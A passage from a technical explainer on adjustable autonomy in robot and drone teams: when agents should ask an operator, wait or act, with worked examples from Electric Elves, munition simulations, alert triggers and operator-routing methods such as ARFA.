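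Pusalkar and Adams did not compare their method with token passing, and it solves a somewhat different problem. It assumes that all leaders can communicate instantly, and the simulation ran on one computer. It also treats robots with the same capabilities as interchangeable, so a drone beside the river counts the same as one an hour's flight away. The method can't yet replace a failed leader, a problem they leave for future work. It seems better suited to dividing a large list of known tasks before a mission, whereas tokens suit a team that discovers its tasks in flight and may lose any of its members.

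## Choosing between asking, waiting and acting

A token can carry a decision to an operator's proxy, but the operator may not answer. The drone that needs the decision must then keep waiting, try someone else, postpone the matter, or decide alone. The assistants in Electric Elves faced this choice many times a day, and the simulation of 80 munitions later used the method their developers worked out for it.

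The assistants, each called Friday, also ran auctions to find a speaker for each research meeting, and had to decide when to close the bidding. Friday could use a GPS receiver on the user's handheld organizer to work out roughly where the user was, but could not tell from this whether the user meant to come to a meeting.

The first version of Friday learned its rules as two decision trees, which are chains of simple tests. It used one tree to choose an action and the other to choose whether to take that action without asking. After that, it never reconsidered who would decide. Scerri and colleagues call this a one-shot transfer of control. It can work well for an assistant with one user and no teammates, because a late answer mostly harms the user who gives it. In a team, everyone else loses time too, so six people who wait ten minutes to hear about a seventh lose an hour of work between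 them.

The developers then added a five-minute limit, which was the same wherever the user was. Users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstation, but an hour to answer a message on their handheld organizer, and about two days to say whether they would give a talk. If a reply is equally likely to come at any moment, 63 percent of replies from the workstation would arrive within five minutes, but only 8 percent of those from the organizer, so Friday would usually stop waiting before a user who was out of the office had replied.

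### What the drone has to weigh

The 2002 model by Scerri and colleagues replaces the fixed limit with a calculation based on four quantities:

- Decision quality is the expected value of a decision by a given person or machine. It takes into account how likely each mistake is and how much damage it would do, and it can change over time as new information comes in.
- The response-time distribution gives the probability that this person or machine will have answered by any given moment.
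- The wait cost is the loss that the team has built up because nobody has decided yet. It never falls as time passes, and it stops growing at a deadline, when the harm from being late is complete.
- A coordination change, written D, buys time by rearranging the team's plans, for instance by postponing a meeting. It has a price of its own, and it sets the wait cost back to what it would have been some minutes earlier.

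A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of such steps, fixed in advance, that stops as soon as somebody decides. A means that the agent decides, and e means that it asks another entity, usually a person. Strategy A is to act at once, and strategy e is to ask and wait indefinitely. In eA, the agent asks, waits until a time-out, and then acts. In eDeA, it asks, buys time (D), asks again, and acts only if the second request also goes unanswered. A number in brackets gives the time limit, as in e(5)A, the rule that caused trouble in the office.

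The value of a strategy is the expected quality of the decision minus the expected cost of the wait. For eA with a time-out at T, it has two parts:

value = ∫ p(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt, from 0 to T, + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers every moment t at which the human might answer, with probability density p(t), quality Q_H and wait cost W. The second covers the case in which the human doesn't answer and the agent decides, with quality Q_A. The value of eDeA has a third part, which covers the time after the postponement. During that time, the wait cost grows from its earlier, lower level, and the penalty for D applies.

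### When a time-out helps

The group of drones at the bridge can serve as an example. It has lost two members and asks the operator whether to go on with the survey. Suppose that the operator's decision is worth 10 points, the software's own decision is worth 6, and each minute of delay costs the team w points. The operator is equally likely to answer at any moment, at an average rate of r answers per minute, so the mean response time is 1/r. With these assumptions, the equation for eA reduces to

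value = Q_A + (Q_H − Q_A − w/r) × (1 − exp(−rT)),

where exp(−rT) is the probability that the operator has not answered by the time-out. (This formula is derived from the paper's equations. The numbers are invented.)

The first bracket is the gain from a better decision, Q_H − Q_A, minus the expected loss from waiting for it, w/r. The second bracket is the chance that the answer comes in time, which grows with the time-out, T. If the first bracket is positive, a longer time-out is always better, so the drone should wait indefinitely. If it is negative, every second of waiting lowers the value, so the drone shouldn't ask.

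Suppose each minute of waiting loses 1.5 points (w = 1.5). If the operator takes 2 minutes on average, the delay loses 3 points and the operator's answer adds 4, so waiting is worth 7 points and acting at once is worth 6. If the operator takes 4 minutes, the delay loses 6 points and waiting is worth only 4. Waiting is better when the mean response time is below 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and acting at once is better above it. A five-minute time-out is never the best choice. It is worth 6.9 points with the faster operator, slightly less than waiting without a limit, and 4.6 with the slower one, less than acting at once.

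In this example, a drone that has waited five minutes is in the same position as when it began. The expected wait is still 2 minutes, and each minute of delay does as much harm as before, so if it was right to ask, it is still right to wait. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent should not take back a decision it has handed over if the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant.

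A time-out makes sense only if something changes during the wait. At each moment, the drone can compare what another minute is likely to bring with what it costs. It should go on waiting while

(chance of an answer per minute) × (Q_H − Q_A) + (rise in Q_A per minute) > wait cost per minute,

provided that the balance only gets worse as time passes.

Suppose, for example, that the group keeps filming while it waits, and the new pictures improve its software's decision by 0.5 points a minute. If the operator takes 2 minutes to respond on average, waiting longer stops being worthwhile after 4 minutes, when the software's decision is worth 8 points. The group should then stop waiting and let the software decide. This 4-minute time-out is worth an average of 7.14 points, against 7 for waiting indefinitely, so even the best time-out gains very little.

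A drone gains much more from a time-out if delays get worse the longer they last. Suppose that waiting loses almost no points at first, but the loss per minute rises by 0.5 points every minute, because the drones' batteries run down and other groups begin to need the survey. With the slower operator, who takes 4 minutes on average, the best time-out is 2 minutes. The drone then gets 6.85 points on average, compared with 6 if it acts at once and 2 if it waits without a limit.

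A long silence can also be a sign that the operator has left the screen. The model allows for this, but the paper's worked equations assume that a person who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the first. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the operator is at the screen and will answer in 1 minute on average, and a 20 percent chance that the operator is away and won't answer. After 2 minutes without a reply, the chance that the operator is there has fallen to 35 percent. With constant qualities and the original cost of 1.5 points a minute, the drone should stop waiting just before the 2-minute mark. Doubt that the other person is still there is probably the most common reason for a time-out in everyday life, and it doesn't depend on an accelerating wait cost.

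### Buying time

Postponing a task can help if each minute of delay loses more points than the last, because it returns the team to the early minutes, when waiting loses little. It doesn't help if every minute loses the same amount. Suppose the group at the bridge can do a useful survey of a nearby road first, which loses 0.5 points but resets the penalty for waiting to its starting level. The group asks the slower operator and waits 2 minutes. If there is no answer, it switches to the survey, waits another 2 minutes, and then acts. The second wait has the same expected gain as the first, 0.85 points, which is more than the 0.5 points lost by switching. The group averages 7.07 points, compared with 6.85 without the switch.

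By the same reasoning, however, it should postpone again after 4 minutes, and again after 6. If each postponement loses 0.5 points and gains 0.85, it never has a reason to stop. The assistant that delayed a meeting almost 50 times had a similar problem. In the later version, the penalty for a delay depended on how many there had already been, and it effectively ruled out a fourth. This made one delay of a sensible length better than many short ones.

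Scerri and colleagues also calculated that a coordination change, such as postponing, is worth most when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low. Extra time adds little when a person answers quickly, and so would probably have answered anyway, or hardly ever answers. They proved that no fixed number of postponements is right for every case.

### How the agent finds its strategy

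Friday used a Markov decision process instead of working through these equations for each possible sequence. In this kind of model, the next situation depends only on the present one and on what the agent does. Each situation, or state, records who has control of the decision, whether they have answered, and the time. In each state the agent can hand control to someone, gain time, or wait. The designer supplies the probabilities of moving between states and the reward or penalty for each move, and a standard algorithm finds the best action for every state.

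Working backward shows how it does this. Suppose a drone has asked its operator for a decision. The operator's decision would be worth 10 points and the drone's own would be worth 6, and there is a 40 percent chance of an answer in any given minute. Waiting subtracts 0.5 points in the first minute, 1 in the second, 1.5 in the third, and so on.

| Minutes already waited | Value of waiting one more minute | Value of acting now | Best choice |
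|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 | 6 | act |
| 2 | 6.1 | 6 | wait |
| 1 | 6.7 | 6 | wait |
| 0 | 7.5 | 6 | ask |

After 3 minutes, waiting another minute would lose 2 points for a 40 percent chance of gaining 4, so the drone should act. The algorithm uses this result to calculate the value of waiting after 2 minutes. The drone loses 1.5 points, then has a 40 percent chance of 10 and a 60 percent chance of 6, which gives an expected score of 6.1. The algorithm works backward in this way until it reaches the start. The result is the strategy eA with a time-out of 3 minutes, although the algorithm wasn't designed to look for a time-out.

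The process for a single meeting in Electric Elves had 2,800 states, mostly because it divided time very finely. Each state also recorded the user's location and the status of the meeting. The rewards covered the value of the meeting, the added value of having the user there, the time others spent waiting, and the nuisance of each message, which was higher for a mobile phone than for a dialog box. Because the solution gave an action for every state, Friday could change its strategy when its user moved. In one case, it asked the user, waited, and then delayed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

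Users who wanted to overrule the calculation could forbid an action or a state. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, or from deciding for them when they were in their office. The algorithm gave these rules priority over any reward. If a rule forbade a state, the algorithm also ruled out any action that might lead to it. When the developers combined the rules of all users, they had ten, which removed 1,180 of 2,760 states but still left Friday many choices.

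A rule of this kind can also remove strategy A for a strike that needs an operator's approval, however high the wait cost. The drone can keep asking, follow the truck to gain time, or try another person with the same authority. The model can find the best strategy among those the rules allow, but it does not determine what the default action should be in such cases. A rule can also fail to apply when the information behind it is wrong. For example, a Friday that had wrongly recorded its user as out of the office would not have applied the rule about being in the office.

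### How well it worked in the office

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users about half of these were late or did not take place. The assistants usually made at least half of the delays themselves, and users made the rest. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the old version's serious mistakes. When it made an error, it typically asked the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

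This was only a before-and-after comparison of the system, and users also adapted to the assistants. Some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their assistant wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. Arriving early prevents wrong delays without making the software any better at predicting when its user will arrive.

The developers also used the model to predict which strategies would be worthwhile, then looked at what the decision process had chosen. The values below are from their calculation and are in arbitrary units. In the eDA strategy, Friday asks, delays the meeting, and then makes the decision itself if there is still no answer.

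| Meeting and user's location | A | e | eA | eDA | Strategy that Friday followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDeDA |
| Small meeting, user out of the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDeA |
| Small meeting, user at the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 | eA |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDeA |
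| Large meeting, user out of the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDeA |
| Large meeting, user at the meeting place | 14.5 | −700 trillion | 25.1 | 23.5 | eA |

Friday often began by delaying the meeting twice. The simpler model did not predict these delays because it assumed that users stayed where they were, but its other predictions closely matched Friday's behavior. This match is a good sign that the software did what its designers intended. It is weaker evidence that the strategies were right, because the same people chose the values for both models.

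Strategy e has enormous losses because the developers chose to make the wait cost grow exponentially, partly to keep the mathematics simple. If such a cost grows faster than answers arrive, the average loss from an unlimited wait keeps growing until the deadline. If the wait cost rises steadily instead, as in the first example at the bridge, an unlimited wait can be the best strategy. Unlimited waits had already worked badly in this office with the earlier Friday, so the conclusion against them was reasonable there. A drone designer would have to find out how the wait cost grows in the particular mission, because the case for a time-out may depend on it.

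The calculation also showed when the full decision process was unnecessary. Auctions for speakers all had similar wait costs and bid patterns, so the developers replaced the process for them with three lines of code for eA. In a test on the records of three auctions, the new code closed them with 26, 20 and 23 percent of the time left. The original process had closed them with 25, 14 and 29 percent left, a difference of a few hours at most.

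To see whether longer strategies were useful elsewhere, Scerri and colleagues generated random cases with 3 to 25 people or machines that could decide. In 70 percent of the cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to whoever would make it best. When the harm grew fast, it was best for the agent to give that decision-maker a brief chance and then act. Strategies with several steps were mainly useful when the harm grew at a moderate rate. Every case included an agent that could answer instantly but badly, which favors strategies that end with the agent acting, but a stuck drone has no such fallback.

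Another test changed the weights in Friday's reward function. As the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose from zero, Friday first asked its user in more situations and then in fewer. When the penalty was small, a mistake about the user's arrival mattered little, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very large, a late answer would have been too heavily penalized, so Friday decided alone even though its decisions were poor. If a drone starts asking less often, a designer therefore can't conclude that it has become more competent, because it may only be under more time pressure.

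An experiment with robots also gives the model some support. Goodrich and colleagues had people control robots under four schemes, from direct steering to full autonomy, and varied how long the operator neglected them. The more a robot could do by itself, the less its performance suffered from neglect. When Scerri and colleagues described each scheme as a strategy, the model gave curves of roughly the same shape. However, they already knew the experimental result and chose the settings to represent each scheme, so the match doesn't show that the model can predict how robots perform, only that it can describe it.

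### Planning in continuous time

The designer of a Markov decision process of this type has to choose the length of its time steps. Short steps produce many states and slow the calculation, but long steps can miss the right moment to act. In the example with accelerating costs and a slower operator, the best time-out was 2 minutes, worth 6.85 points. A planner with five-minute steps could only act at once, for 6 points, or after 5 minutes, for 6.01, so it would lose nearly all the benefit of asking.

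Schurr and colleagues introduced the RIAACT planner ("resolving inconsistencies in adjustable autonomy in continuous time") in 2008 and extended it in 2009. It models the value of each state as a function of the time left, and the length of each action as a probability distribution. It then calculates when each action is best in each state. For a drone with a pending request, the plan might be to ask if more than 6 minutes remain before the deadline and otherwise to act. The switch can come at any moment because the planner doesn't have to round it to the nearest time step.

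The 2009 version also lets the agent interrupt an action at any point. In a simpler planner, an agent that starts an action of uncertain length must continue until it ends. A drone consulting its operator needs to be able to break off when the remaining time becomes too valuable to spend on the consultation.

The third part of the method deals with answers that look wrong. The 2002 model treats any answer as final, but a RIAACT agent can notice that the operator's decision conflicts with its own assessment and spend time resolving the difference. For example, the operator may not know that a road is blocked, or the drone may not know that the bridge has become unimportant. Resolving the disagreement takes an uncertain amount of time, during which the situation may get worse, so the planner evaluates this option the same way it evaluates a first request.

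The formula for eA gives a rough idea of when a conversation is worthwhile. Suppose that the drone and the operator could reach a decision worth 10 points by talking, that the better of their two present decisions is worth 6, and that each minute of delay subtracts 1.5 points. A conversation averaging 2 minutes is worthwhile because it yields 7 points, but one averaging 4 minutes is not, because it yields only 4. In the second case, the drone still has to determine which of the two present decisions is better and whether it may choose its own over the operator's. It plainly should not be allowed to do so when the operator has ordered it not to strike.

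Schurr and colleagues tested the method in a simulated disaster response. It has had no trial comparable to that of Electric Elves, which was in daily use for seven months. More precise timing is useful only if the estimates behind it are good.

### When the estimates are wrong

All these calculations assume that the drone knows how good each decision would be. In the first example, with a mean response time of 2 minutes, the drone should wait for the operator if the operator's decision is worth more than 9 points, and act at once if it is worth less. If the drone estimates that the decision is worth 10 points but it is really worth 8.9, the drone will wait without a time limit when it should not have asked. This error does little harm, because the two strategies are worth almost the same near the boundary. By waiting, the drone loses only a tenth of a point on average.

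Rare disasters are a more serious difficulty. A decision quality of 6 might be the average of results worth 8 points in 95 percent of cases and damage worth 32 points in the other 5 percent. After 20 decisions, there is a 36 percent chance that the drone has had no such failure. It would then estimate its own quality at 8, calculate that waiting for the operator isn't worthwhile, and start deciding alone. Friday made a mistake of this kind when it cancelled the meeting with the division director. The later version avoided it because the developers manually entered a large penalty for a wrong cancellation, an approach that works for disasters the designers have thought of.

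The estimate of the human's quality can be wrong too. The Electric Elves developers assumed that any answer from a user would be correct, which is reasonable when the question is whether that user will come to a meeting. An operator deciding about a bridge 20 kilometers away has less information, and human advice sometimes lowered the team's performance in the disaster simulations that Schurr and colleagues cite. The answer may also be out of date when it arrives. If the operator's decision loses 0.5 points for every minute since the drone sent its pictures, the drone with the faster operator should stop waiting after 2 minutes, even though the penalty for each minute of delay is the same.

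A drone could try to learn these values from experience, but it sees only the result of the decision actually made. When the operator decides, the drone doesn't find out how its own choice would have turned out. It also learns nothing about an operator it doesn't ask. Suppose an operator busy with an emergency has been answering a drone slowly for an hour. The drone estimates a mean response time of 4 minutes, begins to act alone, and has no way to notice that the operator is now free. Occasionally sending a request that doesn't seem worthwhile would correct this, but would somewhat try the operator's patience. Alternatively, the operator's proxy could tell the drones when the operator is free.

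### When several drones ask at once

The model produces a strategy for one decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues note that a user who receives many requests is less likely to answer any of them promptly, but they leave this problem to future work.

Four drones are enough to cause it. Suppose each has the request from the first example, and the operator takes them in turn, at 2 minutes each on average. Each drone correctly calculates that, if it were the only one, it should ask and wait, which would earn 7 points. If all four ask, the last one waits 8 minutes and they get 10 points in total, compared with 24 if none of them asked. The best total is 25, when one drone asks and the other three act without asking, but no drone can work this out by looking only at its own request.

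Asking can also be the better choice when one answer settles several requests. If the four drones belong to the same group and all need a decision on whether to continue the survey, one answer after 2 minutes serves them all, and the total is 28 points. In the office, too, an assistant could have spared its user a question if it had received notice that another assistant was about to delay the same meeting. To find such overlaps, the drones have to compare their requests before sending them to the operator.

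## Picking out decisions and sending them to an operator

An assistant in Electric Elves faced predictable decisions, because every meeting in its user's calendar raised the same few questions. In a large drone team, a decision about coordination can come up anywhere without any drone detecting it. If 40 drones have refused a role one after another, each has information only about receiving a token and passing it on, and the drones in the plan's other roles can detect only that they are still waiting.

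*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, by Scerri and colleagues, uses explicit roles for coordination tasks, which helps in picking out decisions to send to an operator. One such role is finding a drone to film the north bank of a river. The proxy responsible for that search can check how it is going and judge whether a person could help, without needing to know what the whole team is doing.

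### Three triggers

A proxy considered asking a person in three situations: when a role stayed unfilled, when a drone had nothing to do, and when a plan ran too long. It could detect each of these from its own memory or the token it was holding.

| Trigger | What the proxy can observe | What an operator could choose | What happens if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled role | Many drones have refused the token | Cancel the role, or keep looking | The search goes on |
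| Idle drone | The drone has had no role for some time | Send it to a busier area, or keep it in reserve | The drone stays where it is |
| Overlong plan | The plan has run longer than such plans usually do | End it and free its drones, or let it run | The plan continues |

If no operator answers, the software can leave things as they are. This default is cautious because it cancels no plan that might still succeed, but a plan that really is stuck continues to occupy its drones.

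None of these signs proves that anything is wrong. An idle drone may be well placed for the next task, and a survey may be slow only because the bridge is far away. Refusals can mislead too, and the number that should trigger an alert depends on the threshold. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.95, a proxy that sent an alert after 20 refusals would do so for 36 percent of the roles that the team could have filled by itself. Waiting for 60 refusals would cut this to 5 percent, but a role that no drone can fill would then be refused three times as many times before the proxy reported it. With a threshold of 0.8, 20 refusals would be good evidence of a problem, since only about 1 percent of fillable roles are refused that many times.

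### Agents that carry the request

Once a proxy has found a decision that may need a person, it hands it to a small program called a mobile agent, which can move from one proxy to another as a token does. The agent deals with the request as follows:

1. It checks how busy each operator is.
2. It picks a transfer-of-control strategy to suit. For example, it might ask one operator, try the other after a minute, and then decide for itself.
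3. It moves to the chosen operator's proxy and presents the request.
4. It either gets an answer or reaches the end of its strategy and makes the decision.

With this arrangement, the drone that noticed the problem can fly on while the agent keeps track of the request and waits for an answer. The strategy can also depend on the operators' current workloads, which the Electric Elves calculation for a single decision left out. If both operators are overloaded, the best strategy may be to ask neither.

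However, two agents that check the operators' workloads at the same moment may both go to the same free operator.

### The simulation with 80 munitions

Scerri and colleagues tested this on a simulated team of 80 wide area search munitions with two commanders. Scripts simulated both commanders and took between 5 seconds and 2 minutes to answer a request. The researchers ran each of six scenarios ten times. In each run, the agents faced about 100 decisions, passed about 20 percent of them to a commander, and made the rest themselves.

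Each commander therefore received about ten requests per run. If replies took about a minute on average, each commander had roughly ten minutes of work per run, which a person could probably manage. The agents handled about 6,000 decisions over all 60 runs, so the mechanism clearly worked as software. It could find decisions in a team of this size, send them to an operator and resolve them when no answer came, without a central computer watching every drone.

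However, no person took part in the simulation. A script that answers after a delay can't misread a request, lose track of the mission or get annoyed. The simulation also didn't show whether sending decisions to commanders improved the team's performance. To find out, the researchers would have had to run the same scenarios with the software making every decision, and then compare, say, how many targets the munitions destroyed. Without this comparison, the 20 percent figure is hard to interpret. The agents may have picked out the decisions where a commander's judgment was most valuable, or they may have kept the other 80 percent only because the commanders were busy.

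Scerri and colleagues themselves describe several problems. The triggers produced false alarms, which wasted the operator's time. Low-priority requests could block urgent ones, so a question about an idle drone might hold up one about a failing attack. Putting the requests in a better order helps with this but doesn't reduce the total work. The operator also lacked context. An operator who is told only that 40 drones have refused a role can't tell whether they were short of fuel, too far away or busy with something more important, and the right decision is different in each case.

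The fourth problem was that the agents treated linked decisions separately. Suppose a drone is idle a few kilometers from a role that is unfilled because its threshold is slightly too high. One agent asks the first commander where to send the drone, while another asks the second commander whether to cancel the role. Both commanders may answer sensibly, but neither finds out that the drone could have filled the role.

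### Learning when a request is worthwhile

Later research has made some progress on false alarms, at least for a single robot. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed trigger with one learned by a program. The fixed trigger alerted the operator when the robot had moved less than 4 centimeters in more than 12 seconds, or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Like the overlong-plan trigger, it can detect that progress has stopped, but not whether a person could help.

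The learned trigger takes both into account. Jiang and colleagues trained it on data from 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like surroundings. During training, it predicted how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with a person's help. The researchers rewarded it when an alert led to help that got the robot moving, and penalized it when the robot made progress without help. After training, it alerted the operator mostly when it predicted little progress from the robot alone, and in those cases it sent alerts more often when it predicted that help would be useful.

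Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the objects it detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, in random order.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed trigger | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
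| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and further progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload reported by the operator (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying these averages gives rough counts per session. The fixed trigger produced about eight useful alerts and nine useless ones, while the learned trigger produced about seven useful and four useless. The reduction therefore came mostly from sending fewer useless alerts, though more than a third of the learned trigger's alerts still didn't lead to help that got the robot any further.

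This is much better evidence than the munition simulation, since real people answered the requests and the robot covered more ground. But the participants were mostly novices, and each had only one robot. Jiang and colleagues did not study teams whose robots compete for an operator, which they leave to future work.

A request may slow the team down even when it is not a false alarm. *Should we get involved?*, a simulation of teams with different numbers of robots, reports that at every team size the robots completed requests faster when humans collaborated with them, but more slowly when humans intervened. A team that passes 20 percent of its decisions to people could therefore do worse than one that passes none.

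### Letting teammates help first

Some requests take less of an operator's time if other robots start working on the problem before the operator gets to it. Kaminka and Elmaliach (2006), in *Single Operator, Multiple Robots*, point out that one failing robot in a closely coordinated team can cause several requests, because the robots that depend on it get stuck too. These robots often stand idle while the operator deals with the first request. Kaminka and Elmaliach proposed having them work on the problem, since they know roughly where their teammate should be.

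In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach first tested their approach with three Sony AIBO robot dogs that walked in a triangle. They disabled one dog so that it could neither move nor communicate. The other two went to where it would have been if it had only fallen behind, and if it wasn't there, they searched in a spiral. Only the operator could start this joint search, but he could then handle other requests while the robots looked. In a test with eight operators, the joint search was faster than steering the robots one at a time in two of three situations, and slightly slower in the hardest one, where the lost robot was far from its proper place.

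A larger experiment with 25 novice operators followed. Elmaliach and Kaminka (2008), in *Robust Multi-Robot Formations under Human Supervision and Control*, compared four ways to find the disabled robot:

- The operator steered one robot at a time while the other stood still.
- The two robots searched alone.
- The robots searched until the operator spotted the lost one on camera. He then steered one of them to it, and the other stopped.
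- The operator steered either robot whenever he liked, and the other kept searching.

In the last arrangement, the operator steers one robot while another searches alone, and the search ends when either finds the lost robot. This joint search had the shortest average time, or tied for the shortest, in all three situations, but the evidence for its advantage varies. When the lost robot was far out of place, the joint search was clearly faster than either the robots alone or the operator alone, and differences that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. When the robot was moderately out of place, the joint search was clearly faster than the robots alone, but its lead over the operator alone could well have been chance. When the robot was roughly where the others expected it, the robots alone found it about as quickly as the joint search did.

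So the robots' knowledge of the formation was enough in the easy case, and when that knowledge was wrong, the operator made up for it. He recognized the lost robot from a distance about equally fast in all three situations, and he could drive to it faster than the robots, which moved at a constant, cautious speed. Because the robots had already turned toward its likely location, he spotted it sooner than when he had to turn them himself.

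These benefits depended on how quickly the operator could take over a moving robot. In the main experiment, the robot's search program paused automatically when the operator took control. Nine other operators had to switch it off by hand, and the robot kept walking until they did, sometimes past the place where they had seen its lost teammate. This made the joint search 3 to 9 seconds slower on average, and it lost much of its advantage over the simpler methods. With so few operators, the slowdown in the joint search was not statistically significant, though it was in the version where the second robot stopped. A drone flying at 20 meters per second would cover 180 meters in 9 seconds, so the problem could be worse in the air.

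Teammates seem most useful when a drone needs rescue. If its camera freezes, a neighbor can film the same area, and if it crashes, others can look for it. The operator also gets their pictures of the problem along with the request, which provides some of the context that was missing in the munition simulation. Teammates can do less when the team needs a person's judgment, and they can't replace an operator's permission to strike.

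A newer method lets a team try to resolve some uncertain decisions itself. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) describes a planner called S-ATLAS, in which each robot has a language model that picks its next action from a fixed list. The robots choose in turn, each taking account of the choices before its own. To check whether a choice is certain enough, the planner uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's scores into a set of plausible actions. The method uses test cases with known answers to build the set so that it contains the right action with a probability the user has chosen. If the set contains only one action, the robot takes it, and if it contains several, the decision counts as uncertain.

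When a robot is uncertain, the team first restarts the round in a different order. A human operator chooses the action only after a set number of attempts have failed. A new order can help when the uncertainty is about who does what. For example, a drone that can't decide between the north and south banks has an easier choice once another drone has taken the north one. But reordering gives the team no new information about the world, so the drones can't learn from it that the bridge no longer matters, even if the operator knows.

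S-ATLAS needed less human help than planners that used one model for the whole team. Its guarantee of a chosen success rate assumes that the robots carry out every action without error and that new missions resemble the test cases. Both assumptions would often be false for a drone team under fire.

### Choosing the right operator

If a request must go to a person, the team has to decide which operator receives it. The agents in the munition simulation considered workload, but two equally busy operators may differ a lot in how well and how fast they can solve a particular problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) introduces a method called ARFA that accounts for these differences.

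ARFA rates each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. At first it knows nothing, so each rating is a range from 0 to 1, and the range narrows as the operator succeeds or fails. Each robot failure has requirements on the same scales. If a requirement is below the operator's range, he scores 1 for that ability, and if it is above the range, he scores 0. In between, the score falls in a straight line. The average of his three scores is his capability, Λ. ARFA then calculates

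expected reward = Λ × (R − C), where R = g × (1 + τ) / (1 + g),

and gives the failure to the operator with the highest result. Here g is the urgency, from 0 to 1, and τ measures the operator's past speed. It is 1 minus his average time to fix a failure, divided by a fixed time limit. C is his share of all the time that operators have spent on failures so far.

Suppose Anna takes 20 seconds on average and Ben takes 60, the time limit is 100 seconds, and both are fully capable. For a failure with maximum urgency, 1, R is 0.9 for Anna and 0.7 for Ben. If they have shared the work equally so far, C is 0.5 for each, so Anna scores 0.4 and Ben 0.2, and Anna gets the request. But if Anna has done 70 percent of the work, she scores 0.2 and Ben 0.4, so Ben gets it, even though he takes three times as long and the failure has maximum urgency. C also counts only past work, so Ben may get the request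 while he is busy and Anna is free.

When urgency is low, R can be smaller than C, which makes the bracket negative, so a lower capability gives a higher score. If the bracket is −0.2 for both operators, a fully capable one scores −0.2 and one with a capability of two thirds scores −0.13, so the less capable operator gets the request. This may do little harm if the request can wait, but the method is meant to find the most competent person.

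Genua and colleagues first tested ARFA in a simulation with one operator next to the robot and one at a distance. Over 20 trials of 100 failures each, the pair fixed 95 percent of failures in time with ARFA, compared with 78 percent when the system chose an operator at random. Random choice is a weak baseline here, because sending every failure to the local operator would have given 100 percent. That operator never took more than 50 seconds, and every failure allowed at least 50. ARFA's rate was lower because it also shared the work between the two operators.

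They then recruited 20 people, who worked in pairs with a real nursing robot. The robot collected medicines from shelves while both people solved Sudoku puzzles, and it sometimes failed in one of five ways. For instance, another object might hide a medicine, or a package might be too large for the robot's gripper. Each pair first took turns for 20 minutes while ARFA learned their abilities, then did two trials with ARFA and two with random choice.

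| Average result | Random choice | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed in time | 69% | 85% |
| Total time the robot waited for help | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Time to finish the task | 633 seconds | 572 seconds |
| Difference between the operators' time on failures | 132 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

The robot waited less and the two people shared the work more evenly, without getting slower at their puzzles. But only the local operator could pick up a package. Two drone operators at similar screens would probably differ less, so there would be less to gain from choosing between them. The method also needs data on each operator before its ratings settle. That took about 20 failures in one simulated trial, whereas the commanders in the munition simulation received only about ten requests each per run.

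A drone team would also have to treat authority separately from ability. Because Λ is an average, an operator who scores 0 for one ability can still have a capability of two thirds. If the right to approve a strike were another score in that average, a skilled and idle operator without that right might receive the request. The routing rule should exclude operators who lack the right before it calculates anything.

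Genua and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't capture fatigue or mental load. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) describes a system that tries to measure mental load and moves work between people accordingly. In an experiment with 32 people monitoring security cameras on robots, the results favored combining the operators' own reports with objective measurements, and asking for their consent before moving work. Asking seems sensible, since an operator whose load looks heavy may be about to finish the task. But in a busy drone team, it would give the operator another request to answer.

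## How waiting times grow with team size

Every request takes some of an operator's time, even a check on whether he is overloaded. As a team grows, more requests arrive while he is still handling an earlier one, and a drone may wait much longer for his attention than he takes to answer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate these waits by treating the operator as a server, like a clerk at a counter, and each request as a job.

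Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe two measurements that earlier researchers used for this purpose. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can be expected to perform acceptably without the operator. Interaction time is how long he must spend with it, on average, to restore or maintain its performance. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working acceptably:

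fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a drone can work for 20 minutes before it needs an answer, and each answer takes the operator 30 seconds. While one drone works alone for 20 minutes, the operator can answer 40 others, so the fan-out is 41. But this holds only if each request arrives just as the operator finishes the previous one. Real requests sometimes arrive three at once and sometimes don't arrive for several minutes, and the operator can't use the quiet minutes to answer later requests in advance.

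### From half a minute to no limit

The share of the operator's time that requests take up is called his utilization. If each drone asks every 20 minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, a drone uses one fortieth of his time, so 20 drones use 50 percent. In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random moments, the answers vary in length around their average, and the operator takes the requests in order. The mean wait before he turns to a request is then

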